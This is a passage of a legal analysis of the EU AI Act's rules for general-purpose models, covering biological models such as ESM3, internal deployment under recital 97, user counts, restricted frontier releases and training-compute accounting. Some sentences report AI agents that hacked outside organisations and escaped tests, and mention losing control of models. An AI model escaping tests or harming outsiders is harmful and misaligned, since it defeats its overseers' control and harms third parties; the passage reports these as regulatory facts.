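Even a model that counted as general-purpose might not qualify for designation. High-impact capabilities are judged against those of the most advanced general-purpose models, and ESM3 cannot match a leading chatbot overall. The Commission could limit the comparison to biological tasks, and Annex XIII gives some support for this because it refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output.

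### How much do these models add to real-world risk?

Researchers disagree about this. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make several stages of a biological attack easier. They acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and untested, and that their model of an attack simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers current biological AI tools highly capable but unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and notes that there are few robust models for estimating that risk. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that such tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a distinct policy response. Halstead's view supports regulating these tools, but not necessarily through rules written for general-purpose models.

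EvolutionaryScale asked outside scientists to review the risks of the open version, a filtered 1.4-billion-parameter model, before releasing it. The reviewers had access to the model and a technical report, and unanimously found that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. Although the company ran the review itself, the finding is some reassurance about this model, but it is not evidence about the largest version.

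None of this affects whether ESM3 is general-purpose, because danger is not part of the definition. A very dangerous model could still be too narrow for Chapter V to apply. The dispute matters for designation and for whether the rules should change.

### Four possible remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine.

The quickest option is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose under Article 3(63) and then designate it. This needs no new law, but the provider could challenge the decision in court, where the Commission would have to defend both the broad reading and its finding on capabilities. Hopkins warns that deciding model by model could lead to uneven treatment and leave unregulated any models that never come before the AI Office.

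The Commission could instead revise the Guidelines, which it can also do alone. It might drop the language requirement, make an exception for biological models, or add a test for generality within a domain. Dropping the requirement would make every model above 10^23 FLOP general-purpose at first sight, including weather models, and would still not cover the open version of ESM3. A domain test could cover that version if it did not depend on compute. But guidelines can only interpret the Act, so revising them would fail if the Court of Justice adopted the narrow reading.

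A more robust solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it is general-purpose. The EU could then regulate a protein model without stretching the definition of "general-purpose" to include it. The legislature would also have to change the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, which both refer to general-purpose models, and the process would be slow.

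The fourth remedy is to use other EU laws. The export regulation for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, covers some biotechnology but does not list biological AI models. Adding them would address transfers out of the EU but not misuse within it, and export controls can do little about a model that people have already downloaded. The EU could also require risk assessments in the Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, according to LexBlog. A biotechnology law seems a more natural place for rules on protein models than a law on general-purpose AI, if the legislature is willing to add them.

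### A separate threshold for biology in the United States

The United States briefly had a rule of the kind an amended Article 51 would allow. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the federal government on their most powerful models. As an interim test, it set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

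The biological threshold did not depend on whether a model was general or could generate human language. The largest ESM3 model used about ten times the threshold amount of compute. Its training data contained 3.15 billion protein sequences but only 236 million structures, so the data fit the description "primarily biological sequence data". A company in EvolutionaryScale's position could therefore have disputed only the amount of compute or the make-up of the data, which are easier to check than whether a model is general.

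The duties were lighter than those the AI Act imposes on models with systemic risk. Companies had to report on their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but the order's reporting rule did not itself require them to reduce the risks they found.

The order's threshold would also have missed the open version of ESM3. A threshold low enough to include it would have to be around 10^21 FLOP and would probably also cover many academic models. A legislature worried mainly about models that anyone can download would do better to look at what a model can do and how its developer releases it than to keep lowering the compute threshold.

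## Does using a model only inside the company take it outside the rules?

A company that trains a general-purpose model can't claim the model is narrow just because only its own staff use it. The definition in Article 3(63) depends on what a model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A model that can translate, program and write reports keeps those abilities when its use is limited to employees.

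The company's main argument is that it never placed the model on the market. The duties in Chapter V fall on providers, and a company that has only developed a model is not its provider. This argument works for only some internal uses, and whether it works for the most capable models is unsettled.

### What recital 97 exempts

Most of what the AI Act contains on internal use is in a recital, not in the articles. The text, reproduced in EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, makes five points about when the duties for models apply:

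1. The duties begin once the model is on the market.
2. If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and puts that system on the market or into service, the model counts as placed on the market too.
3. The duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, and people's rights are not affected.
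4. Models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
5. The definition does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before it places them on the market.

A company can put an AI system into service without having any customers, because the definition in Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Without the exemption for internal processes, a company that built its model into a chatbot for its staff in Munich would have placed the model on the market.

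In the section "Examples of placing on the market of general-purpose AI models", the European Commission's Guidelines give the matching example of a model used for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in May 2026, cites this example from the final Guidelines, so it was kept from the July draft. Internal use is therefore exempt only if it is not essential for a product or service and does not affect the rights of people in the EU.

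The Commission's example goes slightly further than the recital. Exempting harmless internal uses does not by itself mean that every other internal use places the model on the market. The Commission's conclusion follows from the recital only if the company has also built the model into an AI system, as in the second point above. Most companies will have done so, because staff can do little with a model on its own.

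### What "essential" and "rights" mean

The Act and the Guidelines don't define "essential". In the recital, the word describes the process, not the model, which makes the exemption narrower than it may seem. A software company can't qualify for it by showing that human programmers could replace its model, because writing code is essential for providing software whether people or a model do it.

The word "essential" can also be read too broadly. If it covered everything a company needs to operate, including payroll and tax returns, the exemption would apply to almost nothing. The recital refers to processes essential "for providing a product or a service", which suggests a more direct link. A reasonable test is whether the customer's product would be missing or incomplete if nobody did the work. Assessing loan applications would then be essential to a bank's services, but summarising its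 staff meetings would not. Customer support and quality control are harder to classify.

The condition on rights protects "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, and this includes the company's own employees. If handling personal data were enough to affect a person's rights, the exemption would again cover almost nothing, because nearly every internal document names somebody. A better test is whether the model's output influences how the company treats someone, for instance whether that person gets a job, a loan or a warning. The Commission has not said whether it would use this test. EU data protection law takes a similar approach to fully automated decisions, restricting those with legal or similarly significant effects.

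The recital does not expressly tie the condition on rights to the internal process, so a novelist could also argue that the company affected her rights by training the model on her books, even if the later use was harmless. The Guidelines refer only to processes that affect people's rights, which seems to rule out this argument. Their reading is probably better, because most large language models would otherwise fail the condition.

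A company also has to consider all its uses of a model together. Placing a model on the market means making it available for the first time, so it happens only once. If a company has forty harmless uses and adds one that affects people's rights, it has placed the whole model on the market. Stopping that use would probably not undo this.

### The research exception

Article 3(63) makes an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release. The clearest example is an unfinished model that a company is still testing, which does not yet legally count as a general-purpose model.

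The same words could also cover a finished model that a company uses as a research tool. This matters to AI developers because a prototype is usually finished within months, while a company could use a research tool for years. The recital limits the exception to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, which would exclude a model that staff also use for office work, but the article does not include the word "sole".

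Article 2 contains two further exclusions. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) covers models that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and development and uses for nothing else. Pistillo reads the second exclusion as narrow, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting model or system goes into use.

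Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to separate scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH has lighter rules for scientific research, which it defines as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Pistillo infers that scale and purpose both matter. Training a model to behave deceptively in a controlled setting, so that researchers can study deception, would be scientific, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently in training would be product-oriented.

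Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and clearly serves science. EU data protection law also treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Still, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) also concludes that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models should not qualify under Article 2(6).

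Recent incidents have made it more urgent to settle what the Act's testing exclusion covers. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The exclusion, in Article 2(8), does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but that limit seems aimed at tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the incidents have also intensified a debate about who is responsible for harm before commercial release.

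### Must a frontier model be on the market?

On a literal reading of the Act, a laboratory has no duties for a model it never releases, even one trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, because it has not placed the model on the market and is not its provider.

Article 2(1)(a) supports this reading because it applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* notes that one could rely on this omission to exclude internal models. In its 2024 questions and answers, the European Commission also described the rules as applying to "providers placing such models on the market in the Union". The definition of systemic risk also supports this reading, because it requires a risk that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", and a model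 that never leaves its developer has no customers further down the chain.

A purposive reading, which interprets the rules in light of their aims, would cover the model anyway. It relies partly on the recital's statement that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, and partly on when duties begin. Providers usually have to notify the Commission before training ends, and the Commission expects them to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, starting with pre-training. Duties that can begin before there is a finished model to sell can hardly depend on a sale.

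The argument from early notification is the stronger of the two about timing, because Article 52(1) is binding. But the legislature may have required early notification because it wanted warning of models that companies intend to release. The European Commission gives some support to both sides in its questions and answers on the Guidelines. In one place it tells providers to notify it of models "to be placed on the EU market", and in another "when developing a model with systemic risk". The lifecycle argument is weaker, because the lifecycle determines how long the duties last for a model the Act covers. Pistillo warns against confusing this with whether the Act covers the model at all.

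The word "always" can't settle the dispute alone, because recitals have limited weight in EU law. The Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) that a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but cannot itself be one. In *Nilsson* (1998) it added that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the actual provisions of a law. Pistillo lists a series of later judgments, the latest from 2026. A court could therefore use recital 97 to choose between two plausible meanings of "placing on the market", but not to impose duties on a company that has placed nothing on the market under any plausible meaning.

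Companies that rely on the exemption for internal processes face the same problem, because that exemption is also only in the recital. If Article 3 makes a company a provider, the recital can't change that. The exemption still suggests that the legislature thought some internal uses could count as placing a model on the market, since otherwise there would have been no reason to exempt the harmless ones.

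### The route through an internal AI system

Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act applies to internal models, but sets out two ways it could. The first is to read "placing on the market" broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The Act requires only that the company supply the model for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's law on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo doubts this reading because it would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

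The other argument, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on the recital's rule on AI systems. A laboratory that wants a model to do research has to give it tools, an interface and access to the company's code. Together, the model and these components form an AI system. When staff in the EU start using it, the laboratory has put the system into service, so the model counts as placed on the market. The exemption for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, which are "always" subject to the duties. Kwon and Casper also expect this argument to cover most models that companies use internally.

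This interpretation gives every sentence of the recital a function, but it relies on the rule on AI systems, which appears only in the recital. Article 2(1)(a) does not mention putting models into service. A court would therefore have to accept that the rule explains "placing on the market" rather than adding to it, which is possible but far from certain.

The route also depends on where people use the system. A laboratory whose staff use it only in California has not put it into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but it does not mention models.

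The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. In its view, an unreleased version of a model on sale in the EU is therefore already on the market. This covers many unreleased models, so the dispute is about those that come from a new pre-training run.

Even then, keeping a model internal often only delays the duties, because a company that later releases the model clearly becomes its provider. According to Pistillo, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

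The Commission has hinted that it expects companies to assess the risks of unreleased models. In April 2026, Anthropic discussed its models with the Commission, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. A Commission spokesperson referred to an obligation to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). But the spokesperson was describing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed and which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the Act. The remark does not establish what the Act requires of companies that have not signed the code.

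### Four internal uses

The following cases assume that each company trained its own general-purpose model. A company that uses somebody else's model is not its provider, and fine-tuning rarely changes that. The first three companies might each have trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is above the threshold in the indicative criterion and far below the one for systemic risk. The laboratory's model is well above both.

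| Internal use | Essential for a product or service? | Affects people's rights? | Exempt under recital 97? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank summarises internal memos | No | No | Yes |
| A bank ranks job applicants | Probably not | Yes | No |
| A software company writes the code of a product it sells in the EU | Yes | Not usually | No |
| A frontier laboratory does AI research with an unreleased model | Disputed | Not usually | No, because of systemic risk |

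If the Court of Justice adopted the literal reading, none of the four companies would have duties for its model.

The bank that summarises memos has the easiest case. Only its staff read the summaries, and it could serve its customers just as well without them. The memos will mention people, but a summary of a meeting about office space doesn't change how the bank treats anyone. The answer would be different if staff summarised loan files and used the summaries to decide who gets a loan, because the process would then be part of a service to customers and would affect their rights. The bank should record what its staff use the model for, and check again whether the rules apply when they find new uses.

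The bank that ranks job applicants fails the condition on rights. Recruitment is internal and probably not directly essential to the bank's services, but the ranking affects whether people get an interview and may discriminate against some of them. In the Commission's view, the bank has therefore placed the model on the market, so it must meet the documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models.

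None of these duties would help the applicants much. The rules for high-risk AI systems would, as they cover recruitment tools and apply to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. But the 2026 amendment postponed the main requirements for such systems (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Until December 2027, the bank could therefore have to publish a summary of its training data before its ranking tool has to meet the high-risk requirements.

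The software company fails the condition on essential processes. Its customers never use the model, and the finished product doesn't contain it, but the company can't provide software without writing code. The company might object that the model writes only a small part of the code. That objection is weak if the process has to be essential, rather than the model's contribution to it, though a court might hesitate to apply the rule to a company that uses its model only to suggest an occasional line.

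The company has a better objection under ordinary product law, where a manufacturer that sells toys in the EU does not thereby place its moulding machines on the market. If the software company's programmers all work in Seattle, only the product reaches Europe, and it is hard to see how anyone has supplied the model "on the Union market". The Commission's example contains no exception for this, but the Guidelines require a case-by-case assessment, and a court might well side with the company.

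### The laboratory's unreleased model

The frontier laboratory uses its model to do research on other AI models. Whether this research is essential for a product depends on the product. The laboratory can keep selling its current models without new research, but it can't develop its next model without it.

Leading laboratories already use their models to build new ones. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones, according to Pistillo. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made the training of those models more efficient. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, as Kwon and Casper report. These examples do not show how much an unreleased model contributes, but they make it harder for a leading laboratory to describe AI research by its own models as inessential to its products.

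Research of this kind does not usually affect anyone's rights, although the hacking incidents show that an agent can harm outsiders before release. Even if the laboratory meets both conditions, it gains little, because the Act presumes that its model has systemic risk and recital 97 does not exempt such models.

The laboratory would do better to rely on the research exception in Article 3(63). Its model is literally "used for research", and no one has placed it on the market. The Commission could reply that the exception is meant for prototypes, and that a finished model doing daily work for hundreds of staff is no longer a prototype. It could add that recital 97 requires research to be the sole purpose. Many laboratories would fail that requirement, because their staff also use new models for ordinary programming. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said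 that AI writes about 90% of the company's code. If an unreleased model writes code for commercial products, the laboratory is in the same position as the software company.

But if the model is used only for research, the wording of the article favours the laboratory. The Commission would have to persuade a court that reading the exception broadly defeats its purpose, because a company could then use a model of any capability for years without duties, as long as it never released the model. The Commission seems to have a reasonable chance if staff in the EU use the model through an internal AI system, but a poor one if the laboratory keeps the model entirely outside the EU.

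### Should the rules cover internal use?

Kwon and Casper give several reasons to worry about internal models in particular. Companies often run these models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Companies may also give them permissions that no customer would get, such as changing the company's code or starting training runs. Customers and outside researchers can't notice problems in a model they have never used. The models a company uses internally also shape the ones it later sells.

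Pistillo also argues that excluding internal use would be inconsistent. The Act probably covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. If it excluded those built on general-purpose models, it would regulate weak internal systems but exempt the strongest. This argument is weaker if only the duties for the model cease to apply and those for the AI system remain, but the system rules were not written for risks such as a model helping to build its successor.

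On the other side, much of Chapter V makes little sense without customers. A bank that keeps its model to itself, for example, has no downstream companies to inform. An employer knows who its users are and can discipline them, so misuse by anonymous strangers is less of a concern. Kwon and Casper accept that badly drafted rules could burden legitimate research, and that the line between research and everyday use is hard to draw because an experiment can turn into everyday use without a clear moment of deployment.

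If the rules depend on use in the EU, a laboratory could avoid them by denying its European staff access to its best internal tools. Europe would then lose research work without the model becoming any safer.

The case for covering internal use is much stronger for frontier models than for ordinary ones. Someone can steal a model's parameters, or its developer can lose control of it, even if it has no customers, so duties to assess risks, secure the model and report incidents are useful before release. A copyright policy for a bank's internal memo summariser does much less good. Recital 97 makes roughly this distinction, but the articles do not, so a company could dispute it. The legislature could remove the doubt by moving the rule into Article 2. California's law on frontier models, for example, refers to internal use expressly.

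## Does having few users take a model outside the rules?

A model with few users can still be general-purpose, because the definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act depends on what the model can do. The definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of users either. The systemic-risk presumption in Article 51(2) depends only on training compute. User numbers become relevant when the Commission considers designating a model as having systemic risk, but a low number weighs less against designation than a high number weighs in favour of it.

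### One customer is enough

The European Commission lists copying a model onto "a customer's own infrastructure" as an example of placing it on the market. A developer that installs its model on the servers of one insurer in Madrid has therefore placed it on the market, even if nobody else uses it.

The developer is probably the model's provider, even though the insurer commissioned it. Under Article 3(3), a company that has a model developed for it is the provider only if it also places the model on the market under its own name. An insurer that keeps the model for its own staff has probably not done so, which leaves the developer as the only company that has supplied the model to anyone.

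The Commission refers companies to the Blue Guide, its 2022 handbook on EU product rules, for guidance on what counts as supply. Under the Blue Guide, making a product available requires an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or another right in it. Sales, loans, hire and gifts all count, and the supplier doesn't have to hand over a physical object. The guide excludes intellectual property rights, so a bare copyright licence might not be enough, but recital 97 of the AI Act lists online interfaces and downloads as ways of placing a model on the market.

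A model may count as supplied before it has any customers, because the guide treats an offer of a finished product as supply if it could lead to an actual sale in the EU. But when people in the EU order a product online directly from outside the EU, it is placed on the market only once an order is confirmed.

A model can also fall under the rules if its only customer is outside the EU. Suppose a US developer supplies its model only to a US software company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. In the European Commission's view, the model reaches the EU market with the app, and the developer is its provider. If the developer excludes distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the software company becomes the provider instead.

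Two exceptions in the Blue Guide might help a developer with very few users. Occasional supply by charities or hobbyists is usually not a commercial activity, and handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market. A developer could rely on the second exception if it gave an unfinished model to three outside testers who reported faults. Its case would be much weaker if the testers also used the model for their own business, because they would then be benefiting from it as a product.

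### Supply within a corporate group

A model that a corporate group considers internal may still count as placed on the market, because a parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons. The Blue Guide requires an offer or agreement between "two or more legal or natural persons" but does not require them to be unrelated. Its list of cases that do not count as placing on the market includes products made for the manufacturer's own use, but not transfers within a group. On a literal reading, a US parent that licenses a model to its German subsidiary has placed the model on the EU market.

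Oddly, under the literal reading, whether there is a supply depends on the legal form of the group's Munich office, even though the same people do the same work with the same model either way. There is a supply if the office is a subsidiary but not if it is a branch, because a branch belongs to the same legal person as the parent, so there is no second party.

A corporate group could argue that an internal licence is not a commercial activity on a market, because the subsidiary is not a customer in the ordinary sense. This seems right where the subsidiary uses the model only for internal work that a single company could do under the exemption in recital 97. The argument is less convincing where the subsidiary pays for the model as an outside customer would, or builds it into its own products. The recital exempts processes that are not essential for serving "third parties", but it does not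 settle whether a sister company is a third party, so a cautious group would assume that it is.

### Where user numbers count

Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider before designating a model for its capabilities or impact. Point (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market "due to its reach". The Act presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

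The presumption in point (f) is much weaker than the one based on compute. It establishes only that the model meets one of several criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model's overall capabilities or impact justify designation. Reaching 10,000 business users also doesn't trigger the provider's duty to notify the Commission, which depends on compute.

The wording also leaves room for dispute about which customers count. Suppose a cloud company has 50,000 business customers in the EU and adds a new model to its catalogue, but only 300 of them try it. The company has "made available" the model to all 50,000, so the presumption seems to apply. The company could answer that the other 49,700 use its cloud service, not the model. That reading fits the purpose of the criterion better, because a model that nobody uses has no impact on the market.

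User numbers can also affect whether a model qualifies for the open-source exemption. A developer might publish a model free of charge but require anyone with more than a certain number of monthly users to get a separate licence. The European Commission does not consider such a licence free and open-source, so the developer must meet the documentation duties that the exemption would have removed. A developer that gives the model only to selected organisations cannot use the exemption either, because the model must be available to anyone interested.

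### Why a small number proves little

The Act presumes that a model with more than 10,000 business users has a high impact, but it does not presume that a model with fewer, such as 200, has a low impact. The European Commission can still designate a model with few users on other grounds. It notes, for example, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also counts against the provider, because foreseeable harm is an alternative to wide reach and does not require many users. The European Commission's *Recital 111* likewise joins high-impact capabilities and reach with "or", so a model can present systemic risk with only one of them.

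*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the JRC, explains why reach and capability create different dangers. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm to one user, but it can shift public opinion if millions of people rely on it. The same applies to cultural bias, stereotypes and misinformation. These risks come from ordinary use and don't require a frontier model. Risks from frontier capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, are more closely tied to deliberate misuse.

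A low user count is good evidence that a model is not distorting public debate, but it does little to rule out a cyberattack, because one capable attacker may be enough to carry one out.

The provider's best textual argument is that systemic risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". A provider with three customers could argue that it barely has a value chain. But "can be" covers what might happen as well as what has happened, and harm can spread through products that the customers supply to others. If one customer makes accounting software and the model introduces the same security flaw into every copy, the flaw reaches everyone who buys the software.

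Small providers have one advantage in that the Commission cannot designate their models for popularity alone. It is debatable whether it could do this even to a large provider's model. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account, and Article 51(1) allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot could argue that the model presents no such risk.

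### How to count users

The Act does not define "reach". Röttger and colleagues define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. They leave out people who only read an AI-written article or see AI-selected posts, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count as a user of every major model.

They propose three monthly counts, each limited to people who send the model more than some minimum number of requests, N:

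| How people get access | What the company would count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| App or website with accounts | Registered users | Depends on the choice of N |
| App or website without accounts | Unique IP addresses | One person may use several addresses |
| Programming interface (API) | Users making requests | One API user may serve many other people |

N should be higher than one, to leave out people who try the model once, but low enough to include casual users.

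Counting only API customers can greatly understate how many people use a model. Suppose a developer has 400 API customers and one of them runs an app with three million monthly users. The developer alone would count 400 users, but the total would be 3,000,400 if the app company also reported its users. Such totals would count some people twice, but the researchers expect the effect to be negligible.

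Every sufficiently large company that gives people access to a model would therefore have to report, including those hosting somebody else's model. Röttger and colleagues suggest a reporting threshold in the thousands of users per company, counted across all its models, and expect this to cover hundreds of companies. Each would send the regulator a simple spreadsheet every month. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and might treat reach as relevant to systemic risk only when the total is in the millions. Because nobody knows how users are spread across companies, reporting would start several months before the regulator set the thresholds.

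The researchers think most companies already collect these figures, so the cost of each report should be small. The legal basis is a bigger problem, because Chapter V places its duties on the provider that put the model on the market, not on every company that hosts it. The study leaves open whether the Act allows such reporting.

A trigger in the millions counts people, while the Act's threshold of 10,000 business users counts businesses, so the gap between them depends on how many staff at each business use the model. Ten thousand businesses would amount to two million people if each had 200 staff using it, but only 50,000 if each had five. A provider that sells mainly to small firms could therefore meet the Act's presumption long before its model had the reach that concerns Röttger and colleagues.

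### Open models and sudden growth

A regulator can learn almost nothing from the user count of a model that anyone can download. People can run it without registering with the developer, so the developer may truthfully report no registered users while thousands of companies use the model. Counting downloads does not solve this, because one download may sit unused on a researcher's laptop while another powers an app with millions of users. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, "likes" and social media mentions as measures of reach, partly because they cannot show how many people in the EU use a model or when that number falls.

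Their own proposal would cover open models that people use through a hosting company, but not copies that individuals run for themselves. They leave those copies out because private use is unlikely to add up to millions of people. That is reasonable for measuring bias across society, but it leaves a serious gap for misuse, since a criminal who wants to avoid attention would have good reason to run a private copy.

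For closed models the count is more reliable, but it can change quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its launch in November 2022. Even without such a success, a model with 500 business users in the EU would pass 10,000 in the fifth month if the number doubled every month:

500 × 2^5 = 16,000

One contract can have the same effect overnight if a large software company adds the model to a product its customers already have. Röttger and colleagues therefore think any status based on reach would need regular reassessment, for example monthly. A designated provider that later lost most of its users could cite the loss when asking the Commission to reassess the designation.

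User numbers are a particularly weak basis for rebutting the compute presumption because providers usually have to file their arguments before training ends, when no model has users yet. A provider can only forecast that its user base will stay small, and that forecast depends largely on the provider's own future decisions.

### A powerful model for selected organisations

The hardest case is a frontier model that its developer restricts to very few organisations, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Anthropic announced that the model had far-reaching hacking capabilities and gave a small group of mainly US companies access so that they could fix weaknesses in software before any wide release.

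Anthropic could not plausibly have claimed that Mythos was narrow, because it described the model as a general-purpose frontier model, as GGI's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* reports. It also could not have argued that Mythos had fallen behind, because tests by the UK's AI Security Institute strongly suggested a significant leap over earlier frontier models, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

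Whether the April release placed the model on the EU market depends on where the selected companies used it. If a US company's engineers in Dublin had access, Anthropic had probably supplied the model for use in the EU. If Anthropic blocked all use in the EU, it had a good argument that the Act's rules on models did not yet apply. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS finds it unclear whether using a blocked model to hack software in the EU would bring the model under the Act. CMS also suggests that Anthropic could invoke the Act's exclusion for research and testing before release. That exclusion looks doubtful where companies used the model to secure their own software, since this is real work with a real benefit.

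The Commission appeared to expect to have authority over the model. In May, a spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a later version, Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Giving an agency access for a safety test should not in itself count as placing a model on the market. Otherwise, companies would have a reason to refuse access.

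Suppose a company has placed such a model on the EU market, but only 50 vetted organisations use it. The company accepts that the model is among the most advanced but argues that it presents no systemic risk. Under Article 52(2), the model's "specific characteristics" must be the reason it presents no such risk, so the company has to show that restricted access is one of them.

The company has a respectable argument under Annex XIII. The legislature listed reach alongside parameters and training data as a factor in classifying models, and recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with reach. If having 10,000 business users counts against a model, having only 50 should count in its favour. Röttger and colleagues also point out that the third draft of the Code of Practice listed the number of users among a model's "affordances", which can be sources of systemic risk. Restricting access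 also arguably limits a model more fundamentally than a filter does, because a stranger can try to trick a filter but cannot send the model a question without an account.

However, the list of users is not a feature of the model in the way its architecture is, because the company or a government can change the list within hours. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US export order in June 2026 shut down some versions of Mythos and cut ENISA off, while early users such as Cisco kept their preview access. The order changed who could use the model without changing its capabilities.

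The company's reason for the restriction also matters. GGI presents Anthropic's limited release as a way to balance innovation with mitigating systemic risk. If a company keeps a model from the public because it is dangerous, the restriction is a safety measure, which the Commission will not accept as a ground for rebuttal. The company would also struggle to explain why a model too dangerous for the public presents no systemic risk.

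A company may have only 50 customers because its model is expensive, not because it restricted access to reduce risk. The Commission's refusal to count mitigations does not directly apply to that company, but it would still have to show that a model with frontier capabilities poses no foreseeable risk of serious harm. Having few customers does not rule out such harm, because someone could still steal the parameters, or a dishonest employee at one of the customers could misuse the model.

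The case against the company is therefore stronger, whatever its motive. Under Annex XIII, wide reach is an additional reason to classify a model as having systemic risk, but a model can have systemic risk without it.

Having only a few vetted users helps a provider more after its model is classified than before. The European Commission expects measures against systemic risk to be proportionate to that risk, so a provider that knows all its users may need less elaborate protection against misuse by strangers than one that serves the public. It would still have to protect the model against theft as carefully as any other provider.

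## What can a regulator verify, and what must it take on trust?

The company that trained a model holds nearly all the evidence on whether it falls under Chapter V. The company knows how many chips it ran, what the model can do and who uses it, while the Commission starts with whatever the company has published or filed. How much the Commission can check depends on the fact in dispute, because training compute leaves good records while the absence of an ability leaves none.

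### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the 10^23 threshold, only compute that directly changes the model's parameters counts. The annex to the July 2025 text of the Guidelines gives examples of what to include in the wider count:

| Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Does not count |
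|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider later discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merged into this one or used as its starting point | Training a "parent" model that this one learned to imitate (distillation) |
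| | Exploratory research that only taught the staff something |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training |

Synthetic data is the hardest item to check. If a company generates 100 samples and trains its model on the best 10, the Commission expects it to count the compute used to generate all 100, because the company needed all of them to find the best 10.

This can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Take a company that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which the usual formula puts at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic. The company selected them from 10 trillion tokens that another model, with 400 billion parameters, had generated. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the two possible counts are:

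Kept tokens only: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

All tokens: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

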